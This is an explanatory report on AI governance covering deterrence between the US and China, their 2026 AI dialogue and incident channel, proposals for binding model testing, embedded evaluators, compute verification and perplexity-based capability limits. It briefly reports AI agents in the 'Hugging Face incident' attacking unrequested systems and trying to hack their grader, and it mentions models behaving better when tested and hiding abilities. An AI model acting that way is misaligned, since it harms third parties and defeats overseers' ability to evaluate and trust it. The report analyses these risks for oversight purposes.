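The greater danger is escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja cite an American nuclear warning in support of vague thresholds, while Wildeford and Delaney's article uses the same kind of warning as a reason for China not to attack American data centers. MAIM fails if the United States can deter sabotage by threatening retaliation, but if China sabotages the data centers anyway, the two countries could be heading for nuclear war.

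Protecting data centers to make sabotage unnecessary could also backfire. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Under MAIM, countries are therefore meant to leave their projects somewhat vulnerable to one another, but weak security would also help criminals and smaller states steal models.

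Researchers at RAND have called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defense with aggression, because seeking total dominance is itself coercive and could count as an act of war. Current law gives their view little support, because training a model isn't an armed attack, and even lawyers who accept self-defense before an attack usually require the attack to be imminent. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the bombing. Some historians think it made Saddam Hussein more determined to build nuclear weapons in secret.

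Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as governments come to understand the danger. They may be right, since few people in 1930 would have imagined nuclear deterrence. But a country that acted before the norms changed would be bombing what most of the world considered a civilian business.

RAND researchers have proposed less aggressive ways to reduce the danger. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever develops AGI first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Jervis's distinction supports such measures where they are visibly defensive. A country that could survive a rival's breakthrough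 would have less reason to attack first, and backup power and communications don't threaten other countries. But resilience at home wouldn't keep a rival from losing control of its own AI, so governments that fear this would still need a way to inspect or limit the most dangerous projects.

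## What can the United States and China cooperate on while they compete?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, while they continued to fight over chips and trade. The risk of such cooperation depends heavily on its subject. The two governments could agree on what counts as an AI accident without revealing any secrets, but testing each other's models for hacking ability would make secrets much harder to keep.

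### Why rivals share technology

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give several reasons why governments work with rivals on important technologies:

- **Neither side can manage a danger alone.** In 2024, for example, the United States and China agreed to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency together.
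- **The leader is safer if its rival is careful too.** In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons.
- **Both want to avoid mistakes.** The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed planes over one another's territory, using sensors with an agreed resolution. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.
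- **The project is too expensive for one country.** American and Russian space agencies built the International Space Station with several others. Rivals also share the cost of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, though it is years behind schedule.

The second reason could easily apply to AI. If an American developer found a reliable way to stop an AI from copying itself without permission, Americans would be safer if Chinese developers used it too.

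American and Chinese scientists cooperate far more than their governments do. They write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner for Americans who study AI safety, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

Official talks began later. Fudan University in Shanghai traces them to a November 2023 summit in San Francisco, which led to a first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

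### How cooperation can backfire

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks. The first is that safety research may speed up AI development everywhere. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This helps make models less harmful, but it also makes them more useful.

Cooperation could also help one side catch up with the other. The country that is ahead has more reason to worry, because its rival may learn more from shared research than it does.

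Cooperation could also reveal secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, researchers may need to know where a power grid is weak to estimate how much damage an AI could do to it. Finally, a partner could deliberately cause harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both countries use.

The paper rates these risks for four kinds of work. Verification here means research on ways to check claims about AI, such as a developer's claim about how much computing power it used. Protocols are written standards and procedures. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software. Evaluations test what models can do and how safe they are.

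| Area | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

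Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are the easier places to start, but they don't rule out the other two. Their ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement.

### An easy case: defining an AI incident

One of the protocols the paper suggests is a shared definition of an AI incident. The two governments could define the term to include any case in which an AI breaks into another organization's computers without being instructed to.

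Writing this definition down wouldn't make any model more capable, and it wouldn't help China catch up or the United States pull ahead, because both already know that such incidents happen. The two governments could agree on the definition without revealing any particular incident or giving each other access to their systems.

The remaining danger is political, since countries and companies often try to shape technical standards to suit themselves. For example, a definition that covered only incidents a developer could observe on its own servers would require American companies to report far more incidents than Chinese companies would, because most of the leading American models are closed, while many Chinese models have open weights. The negotiators would need to notice such effects, but they could do so by reading the text.

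A shared definition would also make warnings easier to understand. If one government reported 40 incidents in a year and the other reported 10, the difference might exist only because the second counted fewer kinds of incident.

### A hard case: a shared computing center

If the United States and China built a large computing center together for safety experiments, researchers could also use it to train more capable models. The paper rates this risk as minimal to moderate, because developers already have plenty of other computers and a country that misused a shared center would be more likely to get caught.

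The other two risks are greater. If the center built on existing national facilities, engineers might have to explain how those facilities work. A partner could also use the machines for weapons research or put a backdoor in the software.

The center also faces a more immediate obstacle, because it would need many advanced chips, which the United States is trying to keep from Chinese developers. The United States could hardly let Chinese researchers use those chips for safety work without weakening its export controls.

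Some shared infrastructure is much safer than this. The British government's AI safety institute publishes Inspect, a free program for testing models, and anyone can read its code. Two rivals could each run it on their own computers without giving the other access to them.

Evaluations vary just as much in how risky they are to share. Testing whether models make false statements reveals little that a government would want to hide, but a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge. Methods for testing models can also be used to improve them. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

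Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to compare the benefits of each kind of work. This is an important gap in the framework, because a government that only looked for the lowest risk could end up cooperating on things that hardly matter. Protocols, for example, are so safe partly because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Suppose a shared definition of an incident would be worth 0.5 units to a country and have no downside, while joint tests for biological dangers would be worth 5 but expose secrets worth 3. The tests would be riskier, but they would leave the country 2 units better off, four times as much as the definition.

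### What the governments announced in September

The 2026 talks grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House had not yet formally announced it, but Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it.

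Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Bessent would lead the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry said the first AI dialogue had taken place as part of a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

After Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, each government published a list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI, which are nearly identical. In both, the governments say that they are setting up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and that they agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

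The two texts differ most clearly in the name, which is "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text. Yet IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

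This could mislead readers, because in the White House's text the term just means AI, not the far more capable systems that researchers call superintelligence. The two governments didn't agree to any limit on AI, including on building superintelligence.

The texts also differ slightly on timing. The American text says the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese text says "in November 2026".

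Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list, adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". They have promised to finish the memorandum, and that promise doesn't mention AI.

Neither passage on AI explains how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what the governments would have to tell each other. The channel might cover an AI that escapes from a test environment, or it might cover only attacks on banks and power stations.

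Officials on both sides later described plans for cooperation that are not in the official lists of results. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

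CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups because they could help keep disputes from escalating. That judgment seems fair for the AI agreement too, since it gave officials a reason to meet but left almost everything else for them to work out.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI's safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's own view. It reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, but mentions no agreement about military AI.

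The next day, Bessent told CNBC that there had been one. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, that it shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

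These are different promises. Suppose an officer approves an air campaign and an AI chooses 500 targets over 24 hours. The campaign would satisfy Bessent's last version, because a human was involved in launching it, but it would break the first, because the AI made 500 military decisions by itself. Even if the officer had to approve every target, the officer would have less than three minutes for each one, so the approval might mean very little.

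The two accounts of Shenzhen don't contradict each other. Xi's remark about human control fits what Bessent described, and governments often leave things out of their summaries. But an understanding that only one side has described is much weaker than a published text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

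An agreement that a human must give the order to fire would also be hard to check, because a satellite can photograph a missile launcher but can't show whether a person or a program gave the order. Each country has a selfish reason to keep its own AI from starting a war by accident, but that reason would weaken if officers came to believe that waiting for a human would let the enemy strike first.

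| Measure | Who has described it | What remains unclear or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments, in similar texts | Agenda and permanent schedule |
| Incident channel | Both governments, in similar texts | Which incidents count, and what to report |
| Memorandum on military crises | The official Chinese list | The militaries still had to conclude it |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Bessent, as something he expected | Whether China will take part, and which tests it would cover |
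| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, after the Shenzhen meeting | Exact wording, and any way to check it |

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who should make the rules?

The two leaders have very different views of international rules. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) adds that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. His administration was more direct at the United Nations in September 2025, when a White House official said the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI.

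In July 2025, China proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, possibly based in Shanghai. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, Xi presented China as the leading supporter of open-source AI and promised training programs for developing countries, according to Quartz (2026).

Each position suits the country that holds it. A leader has more to lose from limits that apply to everyone, and China would gain influence from an organization in Shanghai and from the spread of its open models. China's support for openness may have limits. Quartz reports that Chinese officials were discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most capable models, while American officials considered limiting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

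A channel for incidents fits both positions because it doesn't set any rules. Trump could accept it without slowing American developers, and Xi could call it a step towards coordination. This probably made it easier to agree on than a safety standard.

### How Chinese analysts see the talks

Some Chinese analysts support the talks for much the same reasons as American ones. A publication from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack, especially when the major powers already distrust each other. It also warns that AI could give small groups or even individuals biological abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. Neither country would benefit from that, so the publication calls for them to keep talking about AI safety while they compete.

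American and Chinese delegations to an unofficial dialogue reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. In a joint statement published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026), they said that AI is a source of future economic competitiveness for both countries, but also of risks that no single country can deal with alone.

Some Chinese state media and commentators were more suspicious of American motives. According to Asia Times (2026), they thought the Trump administration wanted the September talks because it feared that China was gaining the advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries in July, and predicted that the United States would tighten its controls further.

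They were right about the controls, which the United States tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but that doesn't prove they were right about the motive. A government can want both to limit a rival's access to chips and to hear about an accident in time.

### Reasons for doubt

A communication channel helps only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, the American defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The two militaries already had a secure line, but China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

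Either government could also use the talks as leverage. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. The AI dialogue may be especially vulnerable, since its first session took place inside the trade negotiations and Bessent, who leads the US side, also negotiates tariffs. For example, either government could threaten to stop discussing AI accidents in order to get a better deal on soybeans.

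Sharing safety research could also make a rival's AI better. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models falls under evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues consider riskier to cooperate on than protocols. If American officials explained how they draw out a model's full hacking abilities, their Chinese counterparts might learn how to get more out of their own models. Bessent said that American developers had to stay ahead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

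These objections are much stronger against some forms of cooperation than others. Unanswered calls are a problem for the incident channel but not for joint tests, which don't depend on reaching anyone in a crisis. Joint tests could leak valuable methods, whereas a country can report that an AI has escaped without teaching its rival how to build a better one.

### How much trust does a warning need?

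Supporters of narrow cooperation reply that it needs very little trust. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices rather than an arms-treaty negotiation. It would cover shared problems such as cyberattacks, AI that helps people make weapons, and unreliable AI, but leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. This would give each side less to bargain over, though a government could still walk out over Taiwan.

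A warning can be useful even if it might be a lie. Suppose an AI agent from one country breaks into the other's banking network, and the victim thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. The victim expects the other government to warn it about 90% of accidents, but also to pass off 30% of attacks as accidents. If a warning arrives, the chance that the break-in was an accident rises from 50% to 75%. That might persuade the victim to investigate before retaliating, even if it still doesn't trust the sender.

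The same example shows why an unreliable channel could be dangerous. If no report arrives, the chance that the incident was an accident falls to 12.5%, because the victim expects the other side to report most accidents. The victim would have learned nothing from silence before the channel existed, but now a report stuck on an official's desk could make an accident look like an attack.

MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, partly because the 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both countries also need institutions that can evaluate models, define dangerous levels of risk and have enough authority to keep an agreement going. It predicts that the process will take at least one to two years and produce several small measures rather than a single treaty.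 The two countries would start with cybersecurity and biological misuse, and might later address loss of control over AI.

Regular use could also help. Soviet and American naval officers kept their agreement on incidents at sea working partly by meeting every year, even when relations were terrible. Operators in Washington and Moscow have tested their countries' hotline every hour for decades, often by sending each other passages from books. The United States and China could regularly test an AI channel by sending messages about an invented incident and setting a deadline for replies. This would show whether anyone on the other side knows what to do with a message, though it couldn't make a president answer during a crisis.

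## Which governance tools suit which kinds of conduct?

A government's tools for getting AI rivals to behave better range from doing nothing to imposing sanctions. The right choice depends on whether the conduct is harmful and whether the parties would cheat on an agreement to stop it.

| Conduct | Suitable tools | Example | What the wrong tool could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Productive rivalry** | Leave it alone and keep markets open | A developer sells a better model for less | Rules could protect weak companies at customers' expense |
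| **Shared danger, little temptation to cheat** | Common standards and incident reporting | Developers warn one another about a jailbreak | Punishment could make people hide their mistakes |
| **Shared danger, strong temptation to cheat** | Binding rules and verification | A developer saves time by skipping safety tests | Voluntary promises could put careful companies at a disadvantage |
| **Theft, deception or coercion** | Courts, sanctions and defense | A company uses false identities to copy a model | Negotiation alone could leave the offender with its gains |

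Productive rivalry needs little interference. If regulators tried to save a competitor by stopping a developer from cutting its subscription from $20 to $15 a month, a million subscribers would together pay $60 million more each year. The government still has to keep the market open, because a company that can buy or shut out every competitor has less reason to keep its price low.

When nobody gains much by cheating, the main task is to get information to the people who need it. For example, if the Federal Aviation Administration fined pilots for every mistake they reported, pilots would report fewer mistakes and other crews would learn less.

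Voluntary promises work badly when companies can gain by breaking them. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because competitors could move ahead while it waited. A binding rule removes that advantage, as long as someone can check whether everyone obeys it.

Regulators often don't know how tempted the parties are to cheat. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that developers would break a voluntary standard, which would do 40 units of harm. The standard costs 1 unit to run, and inspections that would prevent the harm cost 5. The standard's expected loss is 1 + 0.3 × 40 = 13, compared with 5 for inspections, so inspections are better. If the harm were only 10, the standard's expected loss would be 4, and the regulator should choose the standard. A regulator should therefore need less evidence of cheating to impose binding rules when the potential harm is greater.

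Courts are well suited to handling theft and deception between companies in the same country, because a judge can examine the evidence and award damages. A government may need sanctions against an offender abroad, but sanctions based on a false accusation would punish an honest company and might provoke retaliation. No court can recall stolen model weights once they have spread, so developers also need strong security.

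### Binding tests for every developer

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed in June 2026 that the US government regulate frontier models much as the FAA regulates airplanes. The proposal has four main parts:

- A qualified outside organization would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
- The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse.
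- The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.
- Developers would have to protect their model weights, let experts try to break into their systems, and promptly report safety incidents.

The testers could work for a government agency, or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Amodei calls the private version "regulatory markets".

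Such a law would remove the advantage of skipping safety tests. Amodei made this point again in November, writing that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

The comparison with airplanes has limits. An airplane carries no passengers until it passes its tests, but a developer can use a new model for its own research long before selling it. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

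Amodei's later proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), covers internal use and lists five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and control over the industry's overall pace. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. Developers would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally.

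The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. According to Stanton, Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do this research. It also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Two weeks is long enough for some tests, but probably not for finding and fixing a serious new problem.

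Regulating too early can also be a mistake. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is hard to control. He warns that a fixed list of safety requirements could direct 95% of a company's compliance effort to things that hardly matter and still miss the worst dangers. Legislators could reduce this risk by naming the dangers in the law and letting a regulator update the tests.

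Another objection is that American rules would help China catch up. In response, Amodei, quoted by Stanton, proposes combining the rules with chip controls, better security and action against distillation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. That is plausible for companies that rely on copying, but less so for those that make their own discoveries.

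### What state laws require

The American state laws passed so far mostly require companies to disclose information. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but it can't block a model for failing a safety test. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois passed its own in 2026.

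Disclosure makes it easier to see which developers are careless, but it doesn't remove the temptation to cut corners. If a company could earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model a month early, a $1 million fine for breaking its own published procedures would hardly deter it.

Massachusetts may go further by requiring outside experts to check the most powerful models for dangers that could cause a catastrophe (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The state Senate passed this requirement in July as part of an economic development bill, but the House version doesn't include it. Negotiators have been working on the bill since 30 July, and it will fail unless both chambers pass a final version by 5 January.

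A national law could follow, since Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. One political scientist told Stanton that he expects them to try to regulate AI but expects President Trump to veto any bill they pass.

### Evaluators inside companies

Testing a finished model can miss dangers that arise while a company is still building it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier.

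Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly the same access as its employees. They can watch training, talk to engineers and check whether the company is keeping its promises. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any agreement on pacing, and compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. They could also help rivals notice sooner when a developer has secretly sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the length of that delay determines whether pacing survives.

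Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and on the 18th it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it said that pooled or government funding would be better.

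In October Anthropic gave similar access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

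Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators are meant to read the secret material and tell the public what they conclude.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's first major report under Anthropic's redaction rights shows how much the public may have to take on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say which findings depended on the removed material.

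A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the omissions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report because the missing information could help other developers move faster. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's reason is good, since publishing a faster way to do AI research would intensify the race. But it justifies keeping the information only from competitors. A regulator with a legal duty of secrecy could read the full report without revealing it to them, much as American nuclear regulators learn of defects that the industry doesn't publish.

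### OpenAI's narrower terms

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements, and blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for the others.

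| Organization | What it examines | Announced scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| **METR** | Misbehavior in a training run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| **Transluce** | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks |
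| **Goodfire** | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Each group gets access for a particular assessment, and that access may include unfinished models, source code, training data and conversations with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the program because OpenAI chose credible partners and nobody forced it to.

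A narrow scope can leave serious gaps in an evaluation. If one of a company's ten training runs has gone wrong, an evaluator who examines one run at random has a 10% chance of picking it, and no chance if the company knows about the problem and chooses a different run for the evaluator. METR's assignment is better than a random choice, since the largest run is a sensible place to look.

Apollo can publish unfavorable findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it makes OpenAI look bad. Apollo may explain how any omissions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a safety monitor had been off for a weekend, Apollo would need to find this in the logs or get OpenAI to formally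 confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell the public about the refusal.

### Are the evaluators independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The article also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It argues that METR would probably have to decline the work under the rules for accountants.

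The point about authority is the most serious. A developer can decline to renew an evaluator's contract after a harsh report, whereas a bank can't expel its government supervisors for writing one. An evaluator that expects this might soften its conclusions without being asked. A law that required access, as Amodei proposed in November, would fix this better than stricter rules about friendships.

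There is good evidence that how auditors are paid matters too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who checked them for pollution. In an experiment there, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors recheck part of their work. Those auditors reported pollution more honestly, and the factories they audited polluted less. Evaluating AI is harder than measuring pollution, but legislators could easily copy this design.

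### Counting chips and computing power

Evaluators can work inside a developer only if the developer invites them or a law gives them access, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors into its leading developers. Rivals could instead monitor each other's computing power. The amount used to train a model is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's speed, the share of that speed the developer uses, and the length of the training run.

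Inspectors don't have to find every chip to slow down a cheater. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and a developer uses 40% of that on average. With 100,000 chips, the developer needs about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount at which California's law begins to apply. With a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips, it needs about 19 months.

Some of what inspectors need is already fairly easy to detect:

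- Satellites can photograph large data centers and their cooling equipment.
- Electricity records can show roughly how much power a site uses.
- Sales records can show where manufacturers sent their chips.
- The time a chip takes to answer a signal can limit where it could be. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away.

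These methods reveal much less about what the chips are doing. Satellite images can't show whether a data center is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Sales records miss smuggled chips, and a company can rent computing power under a false name. None of the methods would reveal an algorithm that gets more out of the same chips.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how AI developers use their chips. Each chip would occasionally record a trace of the model it was training, and inspectors would compare traces from a small sample of chips with the developer's declared training records. If a developer secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random check of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The plan covers only chips that inspectors know about, and it remains a proposal.

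Newer training methods make it harder to tell training apart from ordinary customer use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the developer rewards the good ones, so most of the computing can look like answering customers' requests.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists open questions about enforcing a halt, including which computing power inspectors would have to monitor and how to make sure known chips aren't breaking it. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI development, before they need it. They expect frontier projects to be fairly visible for now, because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

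Current methods could support a limit on very large data centers or training runs much better than a limit on what AI can do.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limiting capability directly by having developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before each step up. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if people couldn't understand it.

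A limit on AI models needs a measure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that on 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens that actually came next, its loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

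OpenAI tests its models on internal computer code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on this code (a perplexity of about 2.7). Models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1). A small change in loss can therefore accompany a large change in ability.

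Under Pachocki's plan, developers would not cross the first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behavior reached a specific milestone. The measure has practical advantages. OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019, and developers can calculate it before the later stages of training.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own figures, but he pointed out that each company tests its models on its own code, so the scores aren't comparable. If one company's code is repetitive and another's is varied, the same model might have a loss of 0.7 on the first and 0.9 on the second. With a limit of 0.8, one company would have to stop while the other could continue.

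Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 10 on a line of code, but one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 20, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.5. An outside evaluator could solve both problems by keeping one secret test for all companies and measuring the loss per character.

Kaplan's other objection is harder to answer. Perplexity measures what a model learns in pretraining, the stage when it learns to predict text, but not what it learns afterwards. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability because of differences in their later training.

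Limiting only pretraining would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". One reason to worry is that a model trained for rewards may learn to cheat. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack their grader instead of doing the task.

Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using perplexity by itself. It could still be one of several triggers for closer inspection, alongside total computing power and tests of finished models. But a model might hide an ability from those tests, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

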